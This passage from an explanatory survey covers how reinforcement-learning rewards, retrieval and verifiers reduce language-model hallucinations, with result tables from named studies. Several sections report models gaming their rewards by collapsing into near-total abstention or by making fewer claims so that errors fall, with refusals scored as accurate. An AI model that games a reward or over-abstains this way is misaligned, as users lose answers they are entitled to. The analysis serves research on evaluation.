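| Qwen2.5 7B, general | 23.0% / 44.5% | 11.9% / 5.1% | 26.3% / 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biomedical | 43.2% / 35.0% | 25.2% / 7.0% | 43.0% / 21.8% |

KARL kept far more right answers than the three-way reward but also left more wrong ones. If each error subtracts one point, KARL scores higher in every comparison except Qwen on general questions, where it scores 2.1 and the three-way reward scores 6.8. If each error subtracts three points, KARL scores higher only for Llama on biomedical questions.

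The reward favours answering because it counts a single lucky guess as knowledge. If a model gets a question right only 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing a right one. When it does, every abstention in that group loses a point.

The model also has to keep abstaining sometimes during the first stage. When the researchers used only the right-or-wrong reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never relearned to do so in the second stage, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

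*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the value of abstaining according to how many of the attempted answers in a group were right. It adds 1 − 2p to the value GRPO gives each abstention, where p is the share of attempts that were right. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt was wrong, 0 if half were right, and −1 if all were right. It is made after GRPO has compared the answers, because changing the reward itself would raise the group average on hard questions and weaken the signal from rare right answers.

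The evidence that this improves on TruthRL is thin. Pan and colleagues tested the models on AbstentionBench with a score that penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions. Their method did better on 17 of 31 question sets, a margin that two equally good methods would produce by chance about a third of the time. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps.

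### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, c. Its reward is

2 × (1 if right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (outcome − c)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 2.96 and a wrong one earns 0.36. A wrong answer at 20% confidence earns 0.96. The squared term rewards a model most, on average, for reporting its true chance of being right.

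The first term stops the model from earning more by giving worse answers. Without it, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 1, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and a stated confidence of 30%, would earn 0.79 on average.

After training, the operator withholds answers whose reported confidence is below a chosen threshold. The same model can therefore be used with a 50% threshold for a quiz and a 90% threshold for a medical service, without retraining. Because the model answered every question during training, it received feedback on every answer.

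This method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to around 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69% on the mixture that had caused the collapse. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. However, the method used a small added classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether it would work with confidence that a model states in words. Che and colleagues tested only one family of models, on short questions with answers that software could grade.

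### Long answers can avoid errors by saying less

A biography can be partly right, so a reward has to account for many claims. Wang and colleagues used a second model to split each long answer into separate claims and check them against source documents. The main part of the reward was 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, with smaller deductions for garbled text and for answers with little information.

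Accuracy rose, but the answers contained fewer claims. To measure how much accurate information each model gave, the table lists the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were true.

| Model and test | True claims per answer, before → after | False claims per answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, summarising and explaining supplied text | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, summarising and explaining supplied text | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
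| MiMo-7B, biographies (FActScore) | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies (FActScore) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| MiMo-7B, broad factual topics (LongFact) | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, broad factual topics (LongFact) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On the supplied texts, MiMo made about four fewer true claims for every false one it avoided. Qwen's biographies improved, with more true claims and far fewer false ones. The share of long answers with no errors can exaggerate such gains, because Wang and colleagues counted a refusal as fully accurate. The trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the biography questions.

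They tried two other ways to keep answers informative. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but this didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. The other rewarded the model for making more claims, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. Kang and colleagues used a reward that adds points for each true claim and subtracts points for each false one, which at least makes this tradeoff explicit.

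### Do the gains carry over?

Most of the reduction in wrong answers carries over to new subjects, but the loss of right answers can grow. In the KARL experiments, the three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy by about 4 points on general questions like those it had trained on, 17 points on biomedical questions, and 11 points on Big-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. KARL itself lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the reasoning tasks and slightly raised it on the biomedical questions.

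TruthRL also did well on grade-school mathematics, although its training questions were about facts. Llama's right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. By contrast, fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" without reinforcement learning made it abstain on 91% of these problems.

Changing the prompt caused a more serious failure. Wang and colleagues put an instruction to admit ignorance in half of a model's training prompts, then left it out of every test prompt. The model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt after training. A model that has learned to abstain may therefore start guessing again if an operator rewrites that prompt.

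A reward based on whether the model knows a fact can also miss errors that have other causes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, examined mistakes in the written reasoning of two versions of Qwen3-4B. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the model answered correctly when asked about the same fact separately. Teaching a model to admit ignorance would not directly address mistakes it makes about known facts during longer reasoning.

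### Figures from commercial models

OpenAI's comparison of two of its models shows on a larger scale how much the scoring rule matters. The table applies different penalties to the SimpleQA results given earlier, which Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025. The figures are again per 100 questions.

| Model | Right answers only | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
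| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores higher than the newer GPT-5-mini only if the penalty for errors is almost zero. Deducting 0.05 points per error is enough to reverse the ranking. GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, it became more accurate than o4-mini.

OpenAI didn't say which change in training made the newer model abstain more, so a reward for abstention is only one possible cause.

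The main AA-Omniscience score from Jackson and colleagues uses the same one-point deduction as TruthRL. In the first results, a model that always abstained would have beaten all but three of the models tested. The best of those three, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8 out of 100, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Che and colleagues warn from this result that training large models directly on such a score, with questions this hard, could at first push them towards always abstaining.

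## What do retrieval and checking add?

Retrieval can give a model facts it never learned, which no reward, temperature or instruction can do by itself. It mainly increases the number of correct answers. It does much less to stop the model from guessing when the retrieved documents lack the answer, so larger reductions in false answers have come from combining retrieval with abstention training or a separate check of the draft.

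### How retrieval works and how it fails

A typical system splits its documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and places them in the prompt. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, for example, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) split Wikipedia into 100-word passages and gave their model the best five for each search.

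If a retrieved passage contains the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, the model can copy it instead of guessing. But the search can return a wrong, incomplete or outdated document, and the model can misread the right one.

For questions about news, retrieving the wrong document seems to be the most common problem. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six models with web search about the daily news. The models generally answered accurately, and when they didn't, they had usually retrieved unhelpful articles.

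A document can also be accurate but old. Lam and Semnani, in *Minimizing Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of a chatbot discussing *House of the Dragon* in March 2023. It retrieved one article from before the Golden Globe awards and one from after. It correctly told the user that the series had won, then added that the series "is expected to win" the same award. Lam and Semnani's own system includes the current date in every prompt.

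Lam and Semnani also cite a 2025 BBC test in which AI assistants often misreported their sources. The assistants introduced factual errors in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content, and 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

### Legal research tools in 2024

*AI on Trial* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports a test of three commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. Some providers had claimed that such tools "avoid" hallucinations. The researchers wrote more than 200 open-ended questions and registered them before the test. The questions covered general legal doctrine, simple facts, and law that varies by place or had recently changed. A separate group contained false premises.

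The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect, or if it described the law correctly but cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34%. All three did better than GPT-4. An earlier study by the same group found rates of 58% to 82% for general chatbots on legal questions. Because the two studies used separate tests, the difference between their rates doesn't measure the effect of retrieval.

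Legal questions are hard for retrieval because a passage can be on the right topic and still not apply. One tool presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The tools generally handled false premises well, but another tool accepted a user's false claim that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and invented a reason for her dissent.

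These rates describe products from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often the same tools make mistakes now. A source still has to support the claim as well as exist. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes a test of five models on 1,200 medical questions. Four often gave invalid web addresses as sources. The fifth searched the web before answering, which eliminated invalid addresses but didn't guarantee that the pages supported its claims.

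### When the documents don't settle the question

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished failures to retrieve enough information from failures to use it. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the context to be true, so a system can apply it without knowing the right answer.

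Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled each context as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and its labels matched human ones on 93% of 115 difficult examples. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, about 55% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the dataset supplies the passages. Allowing more than 6,000 tokens of text made almost no difference.

With sufficient context, the larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) answered well. Without it, they often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often hallucinated or abstained even when the context was sufficient, so better search alone would not have fixed their errors.

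Withholding every answer when the context is insufficient would also discard many correct ones. Leading models still got 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context right, partly because they already knew the answer or could work it out from partial clues. Suppose 55 of 100 questions have insufficient context and the model gets 40% of those right. Withholding all 55 answers would lose 22 right ones and prevent at most 33 wrong ones.

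Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide which answers to withhold. This raised, by 2% to 10%, the share of right answers among those that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models gave. Fine-tuning a Mistral model with information about sufficiency worked less well, because the model abstained more often but also gave fewer right answers.

### A relevant document may not be a useful one

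In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 reports of 100 brain tumour operations and asked it for the billing codes that German hospitals use. They compared several kinds of supporting document, which they uploaded themselves, so the experiment tests how well the model used documents, not whether it could find them.

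The first set of files was the official catalogue of codes. The second gave rules on when to use the most common codes, and the third listed phrases from 50 earlier reports with the codes that applied to them.

| Files supplied | Reports coded correctly | Reports with a hallucination | Total hallucinations | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 37% | 105 | 132 |
| Catalogue | 44% | 38% | 51 | 78 |
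| Rules | 79% | 8% | 8 | 21 |
| Example phrases | 70% | 2% | 2 | 35 |
| All three | 86% | 6% | 6 | 14 |

A hallucination here means either a code that doesn't exist or a real code applied to the wrong procedure. The percentages in the third column appear to be shares of the 100 reports, not of all mistakes. Without any files, 105 of the 132 mistakes were hallucinations, which is 80%, not 37%.

The catalogue halved the total number of hallucinations but didn't reduce the number of reports that contained one. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5 sometimes produced an entirely wrong set of codes for a report, but only when it had no files. The catalogue also didn't increase the number of correctly coded reports. It lists every code over 662 pages but gives little guidance on choosing between them, which the rules and example phrases provide.

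The study covers one type of surgery at one hospital, which also supplied the example phrases, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Lehmann and colleagues also list 66 wrongly coded reports in each of the first two rows, which is inconsistent with 44 correct out of 100.

### Retrieval combined with abstention training

TruthRL trained Llama 3.1 8B with the three-way reward described earlier. The table compares the effects of this training and of retrieved documents, separately and together.

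| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Documents only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Training only | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Both | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With retrieved documents alone, the model abstained less and gave more right answers, but also slightly more wrong ones. With both retrieval and checking, it gave 12 more right answers and 34 fewer wrong ones than with neither.

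Two methods from 2026 try to improve on the fixed reward. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a confidence penalty, so a wrong answer loses about 1.05 points if the model gave it with 30% confidence and about 1.41 at 90%. It also makes the reward for abstaining depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. Abstaining gains about 0.49 points if six attempts were all wrong and loses 0.49 if all six were right.

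They tested both changes on three sets of questions and gave every version the same five Wikipedia passages for each question. The table shows averages calculated from their published scores.

| Method | Llama 3 8B right | Llama 3 8B wrong | Qwen2.5 7B right | Qwen2.5 7B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.9% | 30.7% | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| Three-way reward | 42.2% | 20.3% | 38.3% | 22.9% |
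| With confidence penalty | 37.7% | 16.1% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| With adjusted abstention reward | 37.1% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 20.4% |
| With both (CalibraRL) | 36.0% | 14.2% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

With Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the three-way reward. With Llama, it lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided, so it mostly made the model more cautious. Either change alone achieved most of the reduction in errors. Because every version received the same passages, the experiment doesn't show how much retrieval contributed.

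The other method, AWA-RL, trains a model that can search Wikipedia repeatedly before answering. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. AWA-RL first estimates p, the model's chance of getting each training question right, and sets the basic reward for abstaining at

1 − p^γ

where γ (gamma) is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.45 points on a question with a 5% chance of success but only 0.02 points at 90%. Answering becomes worthwhile at about 25%. During training, the software also lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than expected and raises it if the model abstains too little.

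Zhang, Fan and colleagues applied this to a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had already learned to search by training on a stronger model's examples. On average across three sets of multi-step questions, ordinary reinforcement learning produced 55.2% right answers and 43.6% wrong ones. AWA-RL produced 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong, so it avoided about seven wrong answers for each right answer it lost. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 led to nearly the same error rate, 27.3%, but only 48.8% right answers.

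A fixed reward of only 0.05 made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions when it hadn't first learned from examples. AWA-RL avoided this collapse, answering 45.9% of questions correctly and 29.5% incorrectly at γ = 0.2. The main comparisons vary γ but don't remove the adjustments made during training, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the basic formula.

### Checking a draft against evidence

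A verifier usually splits a draft into separate claims, finds evidence for each one and judges whether the evidence supports it. The system can then remove, correct or withhold unsupported claims.

WikiChat, a 2023 chatbot, combines retrieval with checking. It searches Wikipedia and summarises the relevant passages. It also has a language model draft a reply, splits that reply into claims and discards any that Wikipedia doesn't support. It then writes an answer from the summaries and the remaining claims. Lam and Semnani report the share of claims that were true in simulated conversations.

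| Topic | GPT-4 alone | WikiChat using GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Obscure | 56.0% | 94.6% |
| Recent | 47.5% | 98.5% |
| All | 66.1% | 97.3% |

The check mattered because the model's own drafts were unreliable. The check rejected 20% of the drafts' claims on well-known topics, 45% on obscure ones and 56% on recent ones. But GPT-4 on its own had neither retrieval nor the check, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison also favours WikiChat, because Wikipedia was both its source and the main standard for judging truth.

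WikiChat needs five calls to a language model for each answer, plus one for each document retrieved and one for each claim checked. An answer that uses three documents and six claims therefore takes 14 calls instead of one.

A verifier can also flag true claims. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that checks each claim against five short passages and corrects those that fail. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations. After correction, 32 answers (1.7%) still contained a genuine error. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts hallucinations and the second counts answers. Experts reviewed a sample of the accepted claims and found 95% clinically correct.

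However, only 45% to 51% of the verifier's objections concerned real hallucinations. Deleting every claim that failed the check would have removed about as many sound claims as false ones. Two verifiers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The study concludes that the reliability of verification, not the quality of the drafts, now limits further improvement.

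Some false alarms arise because a checker sees a claim out of context. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in longer conversations, a web search for a single function call in computer code could return "not found" even when the call was valid, so the checker received the whole response.

A narrow check can also miss obvious errors. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes a hospital system, MedROAD V3, that has a language model summarise a patient's risk. A filter confirms that the numbers in each summary match the patient's data. Because of a software fault, an earlier version told the model that a falling troponin level was rising. The filter could not catch this, because the number itself was correct and only the word was wrong. (Troponin is a sign of heart damage.)

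Boulanger also reports that in the previous version, MedROAD V2, requiring a web search to verify medical content reduced hallucination from about 10% to about 3% but made responses three to five times slower. Invented citations fell by 85% to 95%, but errors in drug doses by only 50% to 60%.

He reports these figures second-hand, crediting the earlier paper on MedROAD V2. He also describes an evaluation of 50 cases by two physicians. If the rates came from those cases, 10% would be five cases and 3% would be one or two, too few to measure the reduction precisely. The result is plausible, since a search can find a recent guideline that the model never learned, but it shouldn't be taken as a general estimate of what web checking achieves.

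### Comparing several answers

Another kind of check needs no documents. The system asks the model the same question several times and looks for disagreement. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers with the same meaning and calculating

−(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. If eight agree and two give a different answer, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would score 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

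*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that, in the original work on semantic entropy, the method detected errors better than token probabilities did. But Huang and colleagues found that its performance depends on the model's training. On base models, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. On tuned models, the AUROC fell to 0.51, barely better than chance, because those models often repeated the same false answer.

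*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for GPT-5.4. The researchers sampled at least ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, using seven question sets that included financial questions and handwritten cheques. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. In 39% to 99% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the question set, all the samples fell into one group, which makes the entropy zero.

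Some of this failure may come from the grouping step. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, which can be almost identical for two paragraphs that differ in only one figure. A variant that measures degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries. This suggests that the samples did differ, but in ways that standard semantic entropy did not detect.

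Combining token probabilities across the samples worked better on most sets, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81. This method can also fail when a model repeats a false answer with high confidence. The sets contained 30 to 200 questions each, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Measuring semantic entropy requires varied samples, which conflicts with the advice to set the temperature to 0. An operator can show users the answer generated at temperature 0 and draw separate samples at a higher temperature, but this means generating ten more answers for every question.

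### Errors that the model and the checker share

Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers to 100 questions, and a checker catches 70% of errors. If it works equally well on all of them, it catches 14 and leaves 6. But the checker may be the same model with a different prompt, or another model trained on much of the same text. If it has learned the same falsehood in 10 of the 20 cases, it will approve those answers. If it catches 70% of the other 10, it misses 3, so 13 wrong answers remain.

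Evidence from outside the model helps with this problem, but only if the evidence is correct. For example, a legal checker that relies on the same overturned ruling as the model will approve the model's mistake.

Using the same model to answer questions and judge the answers also makes it hard to know whether a remedy works. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5's answers with and without structured information about industrial equipment. GPT-5 was also the judge, and it preferred the answer given with the extra information in all 100 trials. The researchers didn't check whether either answer was true.

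### Why the percentages can't simply be multiplied

Suppose retrieval alone removes 50% of errors and a checker alone removes 70%. Using both would leave 15% of the errors (0.5 × 0.3), or 3 out of 20 wrong answers, only if the checker still catches 70% of the errors that remain after retrieval.

The real number of remaining errors could be anywhere from 0 to 6. Used alone, the checker misses 6 of the 20 errors. If retrieval fixes all 6, the checker catches the rest. If retrieval fixes only errors that the checker would have caught, all 6 remain. This range assumes that retrieval creates no new errors and doesn't affect how well the checker works.

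Freeman and colleagues describe a related problem with long answers. If each of ten items is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 35% of the time. In practice, one early misunderstanding can make many later items wrong, so the figure may be higher or lower.

Published percentages are also hard to compare because they often come from different models, questions and definitions of hallucination. The surest way to measure how fixes work together is to test every combination, with each fix on or off, on the same questions. Two fixes have four combinations, three have eight and four have sixteen.

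The Llama results above allow two such comparisons. In the CalibraRL experiments, the confidence penalty alone cut errors from 20.3% to 16.1%, and the adjusted abstention reward alone cut them to 15.6%. Multiplying the two reductions predicts 12.3% for the combination, but the actual figure was 14.2%, so the two changes removed some of the same errors. With TruthRL, documents alone slightly increased errors, and training alone reduced them to 20.5%. The combination reached 18.8%, slightly better than the 20.9% predicted by multiplying the two effects.

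Many studies test only some of the possible combinations. Lehmann and colleagues tested three sets of files (rules, a catalogue and example phrases) separately and all together, but not in pairs. Accuracy was 79% with the rules alone and 86% with all three sets, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.143). If the gain is real, we can't tell from these results whether it came from the catalogue, the example phrases or both.

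Adding fixes in a fixed order can also give too much credit to the first one. *BIOGEN*, which describes a system for interpreting gene activity in drug-resistant bacteria, reports that 10% of outputs had unverifiable identifiers when the language model worked alone. Retrieval from two scientific databases reduced this to zero. Adding a group of critic models then made no difference to this measure because no such errors were left. Testing the critics without retrieval would show how many of those errors they can catch by themselves.
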